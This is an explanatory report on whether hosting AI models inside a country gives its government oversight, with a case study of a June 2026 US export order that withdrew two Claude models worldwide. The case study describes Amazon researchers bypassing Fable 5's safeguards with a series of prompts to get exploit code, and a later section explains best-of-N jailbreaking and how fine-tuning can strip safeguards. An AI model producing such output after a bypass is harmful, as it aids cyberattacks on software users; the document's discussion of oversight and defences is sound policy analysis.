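# Does hosting AI models inside a country give its government oversight of them?

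## Where a model runs, who controls it, and what overseeing it requires

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. The developer (the company that trains the model, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek) sets these numbers during training. Any group of servers with a usable copy of the weights and enough specialised chips can then run the model to answer requests. This is called inference, and it can happen far from where the model was trained. For example, a model trained in the United States may answer a German user from a data centre in Spain.

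Many governments want AI models to run inside their own borders. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) note in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that India's data centre policy and the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan both present domestic data centres as a matter of sovereignty. Cloud companies sell "sovereign" services to meet the demand. Governments want domestic hosting partly for privacy and security of supply, and partly because they hope to be better able to inspect, correct or shut down a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) if the servers are on their soil.

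Three roles matter besides the developer's. The cloud operator runs the servers and may also be the developer. The host state is the country where the servers are located. The home state is the country whose law governs the developer because the developer is based there.

### One request from Frankfurt

Suppose an insurance company in Frankfurt has built an assistant for its staff on Claude Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic. The company rents the model through Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that offers models from many developers. When an employee types a question, the answer and any record of the exchange depend on the routing of the request, the system prompt, the safety classifiers, the model's weights and the logs.

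AWS groups its data centres into Regions, one of them in Frankfurt, and the insurer chooses which Regions may process its requests. In *Regional availability by models*, AWS recommends a single Region for strict compliance rules, a geographic profile for laws such as the EU's data protection regulation, and a global profile for customers with no residency needs. Under an EU profile, a request enters at Frankfurt and AWS sends it to one of the Regions on the profile's list, depending on traffic and capacity. For callers in Zurich, AWS's page for Switzerland and Austria lists Stockholm, Paris, Milan, Spain, Ireland and Frankfurt. A caller in Frankfurt with a similar list could get an answer computed in Sweden, so the host state may differ from the user's own and change between requests. AWS stores data only in the source Region by default, but copies it keeps to detect abuse stay in the destination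 Region, according to *Geographic cross-Region inference*. Under a global profile, the destination can be any of AWS's commercial Regions, according to *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*.

If the insurer had gone to Anthropic directly, it could not have confined the request to Europe. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, customers using the company's own interface can choose only "us" or "global" for inference, and only "us" for stored data. Whichever route the insurer takes, its evidence of location is the provider's own record. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty mechanisms for governing models in use, points out that such records show which region admitted and routed a request, but not which physical chip processed it.

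Before the question reaches the model, the insurer's software adds a system prompt in front of it, with standing instructions on the assistant's role, its tone and the subjects it should avoid. Whoever builds the application writes this prompt, which is the insurer in this case, or the model's developer in ChatGPT and the Claude app. The employee normally doesn't see the prompt, and its author can rewrite it in minutes without telling anyone.

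Safety classifiers are separate models that screen requests or answers and can block them, and more than one company may have its own in the path. On Google's cloud, for instance, Google runs a filter for suspected images of child sexual abuse, which *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* distinguishes from the filters that Anthropic ships with its models. AWS sells a filter layer whose thresholds the customer sets, according to Ansari. Anthropic regularly updates its usage policy and classifiers in response to how people use its models, according to its *Voluntary commitments*. A new filter doesn't change the model, but it can look like a new model to the employee, since either can cause a question that was answered one day to be refused the next.

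AWS keeps the model in accounts that its Bedrock team owns and runs, one for each developer in each Region. *Amazon Bedrock*, an expert's answer on AWS's user forum, quotes the company's documentation on this arrangement. When a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the software into one of these accounts, which the developer cannot enter, so it sees neither logs nor prompts. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describe the same separation, with one exception. Customers who use Claude Fable 5, a more capable model than Sonnet 5, must accept a setting that shares data with the developer. AWS can therefore load, run and unload its copy of Sonnet 5, while Anthropic decides what the next version will be.

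A cloud provider's name on a service doesn't reliably show who runs the model. Anthropic also sells a service named *Claude Platform on AWS*. Customers reach and pay for it through their AWS accounts, but Anthropic operates it on infrastructure that Anthropic manages. An insurer that chose this product over Bedrock would be sending its prompts to Anthropic instead of AWS.

Logs are what remain after a model runs. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock customers decide for each Region whether AWS retains prompts and outputs. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default to look for abuse, with a zero-retention option for some customers. Records can also be kept somewhere other than where the model runs. Under OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, chips in the chosen region process the customer's content, but billing information and user logins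 may be kept outside it.

The German government is not part of this chain. To read or change any part of it, officials must go through the insurer, AWS or Anthropic, or seize the machines.

### Five powers of oversight

Oversight here means five separate powers, and an arrangement that gives a state one of them may give it none of the others. The table lists the access each power requires and who normally has it when a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) runs on a commercial cloud.

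| Power | Access it needs | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| See records of use | Stored prompts, outputs and account data | The customer and the cloud operator; the developer if it runs the service or receives shared data |
| Test the model | An account, for testing from outside; the weights and the model without its filters, for deeper tests | Any customer, from outside; the developer, in depth |
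| Learn of changes | Notice from whoever makes the change, or technical proof of which version is running | The developer for new versions; each company for its own filters and prompts |
| Change behaviour | Control of the system prompt, the classifiers or the weights | The customer, the cloud operator and the developer, each for its own part |
| Stop the model | Control of the servers, the accounts or the network | The cloud operator on its own servers; the developer for the services it runs |

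A state can hold any of these directly, if it has the access itself, or indirectly, if it can give orders to a company that does.

Where a model is hosted matters little for testing it from outside. A government laboratory in Berlin can send ten thousand questions to a model in Oregon as easily as to one in Frankfurt. Deeper tests, in which researchers examine the weights or switch off the filters to see how the model behaves without them, require the developer's consent or a copy of the weights. Published evaluations are a weak substitute for these tests. Ansari found that the evaluation reports cloud vendors now support are descriptive, so outsiders have to trust that whoever wrote them was honest.

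Changes to a model are hard to detect from outside. Some chips can run a program in a sealed enclave and issue a cryptographic statement of what is running there, which would let a regulator confirm that the model has not changed. None of the four vendors in Ansari's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS) offers this through the interface its customers use. Without it, a government has to trust the developer to report changes, or repeatedly ask the model the same test questions and see whether the answers change.

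Anyone who controls a model's system prompt or a filter can change its surface behaviour. Lasting changes to what the model knows or will do require further training, and therefore access to its weights. Whoever can train the model further can also make it less safe, because fine-tuning (additional training on a small set of examples) can remove the safeguards inside it, though filters that run outside the model may survive.

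Physical possession of the servers gives a government limited power to stop a model. If German officials shut down AWS's Frankfurt Region, inference there would end, along with every other service in the same buildings, but users could still reach the model in Ireland. A developer that controls access can withdraw its model everywhere at once, and its home government can order it to. *The Sovereignty Paradox*, by Axon Partners Group, describes a US export-control order that led Anthropic to switch off two Claude models worldwide in June 2026.

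All of this assumes that the intermediary company cooperates. Fifteen of Ansari's twenty mechanisms, including request logs, output filters and regional limits on inference, already have a technical basis in commercial products, but none of them rates as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A developer that ships its weights to a government's own servers cannot count on its customer's cooperation and so faces the same problem, as does a government dealing with a foreign cloud operator that it cannot compel.

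### Four ways of hosting

A regional endpoint is the ordinary commercial service with a commitment about location. The commitment may cover data residency (where a company stores prompts and outputs) or inference residency (where it processes them). Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* treats the two as separate choices. A sovereign cloud also limits foreign ownership, staff or access, for example by allowing only local residents to operate the servers.

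In an isolated deployment, a closed model runs on a network the developer cannot connect to, so an update arrives only when the customer lets someone bring it in. Self-hosting an open-weight model gives the customer more control. Anyone may download the weights, and a ministry can run them on its own machines, alter them and keep the same version for as long as it likes. It must also do the testing, filtering and repair that a developer would otherwise do.

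### The grounds on which a state gives orders

A state exercises most of the five powers through companies, so it needs a legal ground for telling a company what to do. Richardson and colleagues take the main grounds from the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a standard reference work for American lawyers.

Territory is the most familiar basis for a state's authority. A state may regulate conduct within its borders, where it also has the police and courts to enforce its orders.

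A state can regulate its citizens and companies abroad on the basis of their nationality, so the United States can regulate what AWS does at a data centre in Frankfurt. The United States and China both have laws, including the American CLOUD Act, that require their companies to hand over data wherever they keep it.

A state may also act on conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. The Restatement places this under the territorial principle, but it deserves separate treatment for AI because it does not require servers in the country. A government can impose duties on any company that sells to its residents and close its market to those that refuse. The EU's AI Act reaches foreign developers in this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. As Ansari observes, this threshold does not count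 computation used for inference. Moving the servers that run a model from Virginia to Frankfurt would therefore not change whether the model exceeds it.

Several governments can therefore claim authority over the insurer's single request. Germany can because the user is there, and perhaps the server too, while Sweden can if AWS sent the request to Stockholm. The United States has a claim because AWS and Anthropic are American, and the EU has one because both companies sell there. Richardson and colleagues distinguish such claims from control. Whether a government obtains the data or restricts the computing depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. Local servers help most with enforcement, since officials can search a building in their own country without asking another government for help.

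### Whose servers stand inside the border

A data centre on a country's soil may still belong to a foreign company and run on foreign chips. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu therefore divide compute sovereignty, a state's control over the computing that AI needs, into three levels: the amount of AI computing on the country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the vendors whose chips power them.

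A country's standing can differ sharply between the levels. The three researchers took a census of nine cloud providers, which together hold roughly 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 cloud regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, had AI chips. The EU has 27 of those 132 on its territory, compared with 26 in the United States and 22 in China. But US companies run 87 of them, Chinese companies 39 and European companies only six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Even if all six European-run regions were in the EU, non-European companies would run the other 21 there. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have AI data centres in the census that are both on their own territory and owned by their own companies. The census leaves out smaller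 local providers, so it understates what some countries have. Most of the chips came from the American company Nvidia.

A state can search or switch off hardware on its territory. If the operator is foreign, its home government can also demand the logs or order the service to end. The chip vendor's nationality matters mostly for future supply, since vendors do not ordinarily see the prompts their chips process.

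Richardson and colleagues examined the operator's nationality in a larger but rougher sample. They searched for projects in 193 countries and found 775 existing or planned ones in 123 of them, all outside the United States, with a combined value of $360 billion. They used a standard question to ask Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", giving data centres, supercomputers, sovereign clouds and partnerships with large companies as examples. When the result was unclear they searched by hand, and they checked every entry against its sources before including it. Collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. A company counted as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there.

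US companies operated 18% of the projects by number and 48% by value. Among projects with a reported AI use, they operated 27% by number and 56% by value. Identified domestic operators outside China accounted for 11% of the value. The paper puts the foreign-operated share at about 53%, but this includes Chinese companies' data centres in China. Without them, the share is about 49%.

The researchers then combined their result with an industry estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% brings the share that American law could reach to about 76%.

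The 76% figure is less certain than it looks. It uses investment as a measure of computing capacity, and some of that investment is in unbuilt projects. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value, so the US share of the sample could be anywhere from 48% to 84%. They also expect Chinese projects to be under-reported, which would make the 76% figure too high. The search question may also have affected the figure, since partnerships with large companies are the projects most likely to involve an American cloud and to make the news. Consistent with the census, the study supports the narrower conclusion that a large part of the computing that countries host, especially the most expensive part, is subject to a foreign government as well as the local one.

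### What local hosting might and might not give

The best argument for local hosting is that a government can physically reach the machines and the people who run them. Police can enter a data centre. A court can order the technicians there to preserve a disk or produce a log, and can punish them if they refuse. As a last resort, officials can cut the power. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which is jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and act on them. A state that has legal rights but all its computing abroad has little operational sovereignty. If this argument is sound, host states should have been able to obtain records from a model, or stop it, in cases where states that only bought access could not.

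The counterargument is that the machines' location does not determine who decides what they run. Singh and Sengupta (2025) observe in *Sovereign AI* that rules keeping data in the country do not prevent foreign companies from accessing and managing it. A country can also lose control of a model through later updates. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Stanford HAI's survey of what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI sell as AI sovereignty, finds that these products increase domestic control over infrastructure and data but often only change the form of a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. A host state can end a service, but it cannot make a foreign developer supply the next version.

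On this second view, the five powers should depend on who controls the weights and the channel for updates, and on which governments the developer cannot risk defying. It would be strong evidence for this view if a host state learned of a change to a model on its own soil only after the model's users did, or if a government with no servers got a developer to alter a model by threatening the developer's sales.

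## The US order that switched off two Claude models worldwide in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strict safety classifiers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdrew them from all its customers. Some of the servers running Fable 5 at the time were in Sweden, so the country had a frontier model on its own soil, as supporters of local hosting want.

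### Eighteen days of export controls

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior US officials that his company's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to media reports collected in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time the next day, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced that evening that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed available.

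Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick eased the restrictions by allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 remained off. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

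### The servers in Stockholm

Before the order, a European customer could use Fable 5 without sending requests outside Europe. AWS launched the model on Bedrock in two Regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* documentation listed an option to process requests within Stockholm alone, and an EU profile for customers who connected through Frankfurt, Paris, Milan, Ireland or Spain. AWS must therefore have had a copy of the weights in Sweden.

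On the night of 12 June, AWS told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) preserves the notice, and Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* has the same wording. Lutnick had written to Anthropic, which had to ask AWS to act because it cannot enter the accounts where AWS keeps the models. None of these steps required anything from the Swedish government. The data centre did not have to close either, since AWS told customers they could keep using Anthropic's other models.

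The same thing happened on the other large clouds. Google had made Fable 5 generally available on launch day, according to Gerstenhaber's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). GitHub (2026), Microsoft's programming service, suspended the model in all its Copilot products on 12 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised on 30 June to re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, so all three had lost it. Microsoft kept offering other Claude models on Foundry, with a choice of global or US-only processing, according to Virtualization Review's *As Fable, Mythos Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026). Resellers had no more control than their customers, and Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* told users that the company did not know if or when the model would return.

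European officials turned to diplomacy. The European Commission warned that the controls should not discriminate, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", quoted in The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The Commission also held talks with Washington about restoring access. None of these efforts relied on the copy of the model in Sweden.

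Swedish authorities could, in principle, have tried to seize the machines or order AWS's local staff to keep the service running. Such an order would have left AWS facing conflicting demands from Sweden and the United States, which has authority over the whole company. Even if officials had managed to run a seized copy, they would have had no updates or support from Anthropic.

Fable 5's return also showed that a country can stop hosting a model without any decision by its government. On 1 July, the Japanese cloud company Classmethod found the model in five Bedrock Regions, according to its *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Ireland was the only European Region among them, and Stockholm no longer offered the model. By early November, European customers could use it only through the global profile, under which AWS may process a request anywhere, according to a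 later version of AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. AWS gives no reason for the change.

### How an export control reaches a hosted model

US export controls cover technology as well as physical goods. The Commerce Department administers them through the Export Administration Regulations, and companies must apply for a licence to export controlled items. Most controls appear in public rules, but the department can also send one company a private letter saying that it now needs a licence, with immediate effect. Commerce has regularly used these "is-informed" letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June order the first known use of export controls against a particular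 frontier model.

Bloomberg obtained Lutnick's letter, and *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reprints part of Bloomberg's report. Anthropic needed a licence for four kinds of transaction.

| Transaction | Meaning | What it could mean for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States | Sending the weights from Virginia to Stockholm |
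| Re-export | Sending it on from one foreign country to another | Copying the weights from Stockholm to Frankfurt |
| In-country transfer | Passing it to a new user or use within the same foreign country | Handing the Stockholm copy to a Swedish company |
| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | Letting a French researcher in San Francisco work with the weights |

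Re-exports and in-country transfers both concern items that have already left the United States. The regulations therefore still apply to an American product abroad, including a copy of the weights in Sweden.

The order covered people living in America because the law treats releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Lutnick used the regulations' broad definition of a foreign person, which covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, and any company not incorporated in the United States.

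To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to determine each user's nationality within hours. An internet address gives a rough location but not citizenship, and Anthropic could not serve a Canadian even in Chicago. Greenberg Traurig warned that the duty could extend to any internal tool or software agent that passed requests to the models, in which case Anthropic would also have had to know who was using its business customers' software. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to the Miami Herald. Shutting out everyone was the only safe way to comply that evening. The list of approved organisations on 26 June was more selective, but it took two weeks to negotiate.

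### Doubts about the legal basis

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two main provisions Lutnick cited. The first restricts exports for military-intelligence purposes to users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It fits the order badly because the order applied to all foreigners and Lutnick named no military-intelligence use. The second allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

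Even if the models are controlled technology, it is doubtful that letting someone use them counts as exporting them. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the weights or the code. In a 2016 rule, Commerce explained that potential access to technology is not a release of it, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The government's best reply is that enough access may transfer some of the technology itself through distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. The essay responds that the rule on deemed exports leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, it argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answers a controlled release.

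Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He finds the legal framework plausible on its face and suggests that some of the models' answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. But the order covered the models as a whole. Rozenshtein concedes that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software remotely. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend them to remote access to controlled technology.

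Everyone in this debate agrees that export law covers a model's weights more clearly than any other part. A control on weights alone could still affect people who use Claude through Bedrock. AWS needs a copy of the weights in Stockholm to serve Fable 5 from there, and sending one to Sweden is literally an export. Rozenshtein overlooks this when he infers that such a control would not affect ordinary users because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. If a court adopted the critics' reading, Commerce could no longer stop a European from using a model in Virginia, because that person receives only text, but it could still stop new weights from reaching Stockholm. Hosting a US model locally would then make it easier for Washington to interrupt the service.

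On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order and requested answers by 26 June (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the export-control statute's interagency and public-notice process for emerging technology, what evidence it had of military-intelligence use, and whether other models had the same capability. On 23 June, an American customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under the statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

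Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the procedure at a House hearing in July. He said that an is-informed letter does not need the review by other departments that a licence application gets, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Five senators sent a letter on 3 August, released by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), asking what authority the government had to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States and what appeal a company would have. They also warned that allies might doubt whether American models would be available when needed.

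Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it within hours, and got the models switched back on by negotiating. Foreign users were therefore cut off whether or not the order was lawful. A foreign government that hopes American courts will protect its access has to allow for the time a case takes and the possibility that the developer will prefer to settle.

### Amazon's test and the two accounts of it

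Amazon hosted Fable 5 in Stockholm, but it did not need to host the model to influence the order. Its researchers got around the safeguards by sending the model a series of prompts, which any customer could have done. The model then identified weaknesses in software, and in one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. Nolan cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked for feedback on the model. An Amazon spokesperson told Nolan that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details.

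Officials listened to Amazon, which gave it an advantage over other testers. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, attributed the discovery to a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, supplies some of its computing, and takes part in Project Glasswing. Hosting is part of that relationship, so it may have helped Amazon get officials to listen. When a member of Congress asked about Jassy's reported warning, Kessler neither confirmed nor denied it, and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks.

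The administration described the order as a last resort. David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said the bypass was serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work. Other officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate.

Anthropic regarded the bypass as narrow and the order as an overreaction. A person familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a security threat. When Anthropic later ran tests, several less capable models found the same weaknesses in the software, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every developer's models over flaws of this size, nearly all new releases would stop. The company wants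 the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Some critics suspected that the order was retaliation for Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied this.

Anthropic has the better evidence on how severe this bypass was. It named the models it had tested, while Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter and Kessler did not describe the evaluation he relied on. But officials had to decide within about a day, and without its safeguards the model was better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Their worry that one bypass might lead to others was not unreasonable.

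### What Washington obtained

Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier in cooperation with the government. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the new safeguards and those in place when Lutnick issued his order, and considered both extraordinarily strong.

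Anthropic also promised the US government early access to any future model that significantly advances capabilities that matter for national security, and to that model's safeguards. It said it would assign technical staff to help with the tests, notify officials of serious bypasses, and share the new safeguards it builds in response. It also promised computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and said it would work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

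The United States had stopped a model, had its behaviour changed, and secured testing and notice of some later changes. Of the five powers of oversight, only access to records of use is missing from the published terms, although Anthropic promised advance copies of its reports on misuse. None of this depended on where the model ran. The new classifier applied to programmers in Stockholm and Seattle alike, and Anthropic mentions no European authority in its account of how the classifier was developed. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, which shows that a foreign government can get that kind of access by cooperating with the developer, but the cut-off still applied to British users.

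The commitments are formally voluntary, but companies make them under the threat of another order. An executive order of 2 June invites developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow that route. On 26 June, OpenAI limited public access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration, as the five senators pointed out. When the controls on Anthropic ended, the company was still coordinating with the US government over which foreign partners could have Mythos 5.

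### What Austria's proposal would have to move

In late June Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, suggested that the EU host Anthropic. In a letter to Virkkunen he called for the "strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic" in the Union and offered legal certainty, market access and capital, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*. He acknowledged that people would doubt the plan was feasible, and did not explain how it would work. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) noted that he might have meant a subsidiary, a data-residency arrangement or an equity stake. The terms of the June order indicate which of these would have kept Fable 5 running.

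Fable 5 already ran in Stockholm, and European customers lost it along with everyone else, so more servers in Europe would not have helped. Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) describes the Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. The Act would have made no difference either, because new data centres would help a European developer that needed room to train and run its own models but would not give Europe any rights over an American developer's models.

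Weights would have been more useful, because if a European company or ministry had held a working copy on machines that neither Anthropic nor AWS could reach, nobody in America could have switched it off remotely. An is-informed letter is addressed to a particular company, so Commerce would probably have needed another letter or a general rule to bind the European holder. It could have issued one, and a European company with business in the United States would have had good reason to obey. Washington's clearest power under export law is to forbid shipping weights abroad, so the copy would also have had to arrive before the dispute began, and each later update would be another export.

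An Austrian subsidiary would have counted as a foreign person, so the June order would have barred Anthropic from giving it access to the models. If the parent company moved its legal seat to Vienna, it would become a foreign person too. Under controls like those of June, it would need an American licence to receive its own weights from servers in the United States.

The European company would also need enough staff to maintain its models and train new ones without American help. American engineers who moved to Vienna would still be subject to US law, and their European colleagues could not lawfully receive controlled technology from the United States without a licence.

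The order would therefore have failed only if Anthropic had already moved its weights, legal seat and research out of the United States and had been running its models on computers that no American company controlled. Anthropic would then have been a European developer in all but origin, and it would have needed the US government's permission to move the weights abroad. Even after such a move, Washington could have restricted its supply of chips, and US export rules cover some foreign products made with American technology.

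A smaller arrangement, such as a European shareholding or a guaranteed supply contract, would leave the company under American law. Legion claimed a contractual right to Fable 5 and lost access anyway. The best argument for Pröll's idea is political. A cut-off would harm the United States more if Anthropic had European shareholders and earned more of its revenue in Europe. Rozenshtein thought both sides wanted a quick settlement, the government because a long ban could shake confidence in American AI. A larger European stake might add to that pressure and shorten a future cut-off. But in June the administration accepted the loss of service to American customers as well as foreign ones, and it began restoring access with organisations in the United States.

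## Changes a developer makes to a model hosted in another country

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, three days before the US export order, it set a new condition that business customers' prompts and the model's answers be stored for 30 days, whichever platform they used. The rule applied in Stockholm as well as Virginia, and Anthropic did not need Sweden's agreement to impose it. Developers can also change a hosted model by replacing its weights, system prompt or classifiers, and users may not find out.

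### Thirty days of records

Many businesses had used earlier Claude models under zero data retention agreements, in which the provider discards each prompt and answer after handling the request. The new rule overrode those agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*.

Anthropic wanted the records because some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged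 it or the law requires the company to keep it.

On Amazon Bedrock, the rule contradicted the older promise that developers would not see customers' prompts. For Fable 5, AWS required a setting called `provider_data_share`, which let AWS store prompts and outputs and share them with the developer. This was the only retention setting AWS listed as allowed for Fable 5, and Bedrock blocked requests to the model from customers who had chosen to store nothing. AWS warned at the launch that the data of customers who opted in would "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

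AWS promised that nothing would change for models released before Fable 5. These included Opus 4.8, which answered when Fable 5's classifiers blocked a request. In June AWS wrote in one passage that it alone retained Opus 4.8 data, but in another that the model's replacement answers were not retained. By October it had settled on retaining nothing. Because the replacement answers followed Opus 4.8's rules, Anthropic could in principle have seen a suspicious question to Fable 5 without seeing the answer.

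### The country where the records were stored

AWS kept the records in the Region that processed the request. A customer who confined Fable 5 to Stockholm therefore had its records in Sweden. If a customer in Frankfurt used the EU profile, its records could be in Sweden or another European country, depending on where AWS had sent the request.

It is less clear whether a second copy went to Anthropic. AWS's warning in June implied that it would, but by July Anthropic was telling Bedrock customers that retained data "stays in AWS". Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* suggests that both statements could be true if Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read the data in AWS's storage. By October AWS had reclassified `provider_data_share` as a legacy setting and written that it did not share content with developers "today", which leaves open whether any prompts reached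 Anthropic in the summer. Under the replacement setting, `aws_review`, Amazon's own staff do any human review.

Where data was stored and processed also depended on which company sold the service. Anthropic stored its direct customers' records in the United States. Google stored the logs in the region its customer had selected, but required customers to enable sharing with Anthropic, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. On Microsoft's Foundry, Anthropic ran the inference and processed the data, and customers could not confine the processing to Europe.

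When Fable 5.1 followed around the end of August, AWS launched it on Bedrock only through a US profile and a global one. Records were still stored wherever the prompts were processed, so customers who wanted the newer model could no longer require that their prompts be stored in Europe.

### The objections and the revision

Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 within a day of the launch while its lawyers assessed the rule. The company was worried about customer data and confidential information. It was also selling the model to its customers through Foundry.

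Securosis argued that Bedrock's whole value had been as a neutral go-between, and that AWS had given security teams no warning. One command could turn on data sharing for an entire account. European customers also worried that US authorities might demand the data Anthropic could read, because it is an American company. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quotes a German user on Reddit who called the rule "a deal breaker", and another who could not legally share health data with Anthropic without a separate contract. A few anonymous comments cannot show how many companies stayed away, and the export order cut off everyone three days later.

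In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one. It still called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

OpenAI chose not to follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, described in its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Prompts and answers stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can share the content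 if it wants to appeal.

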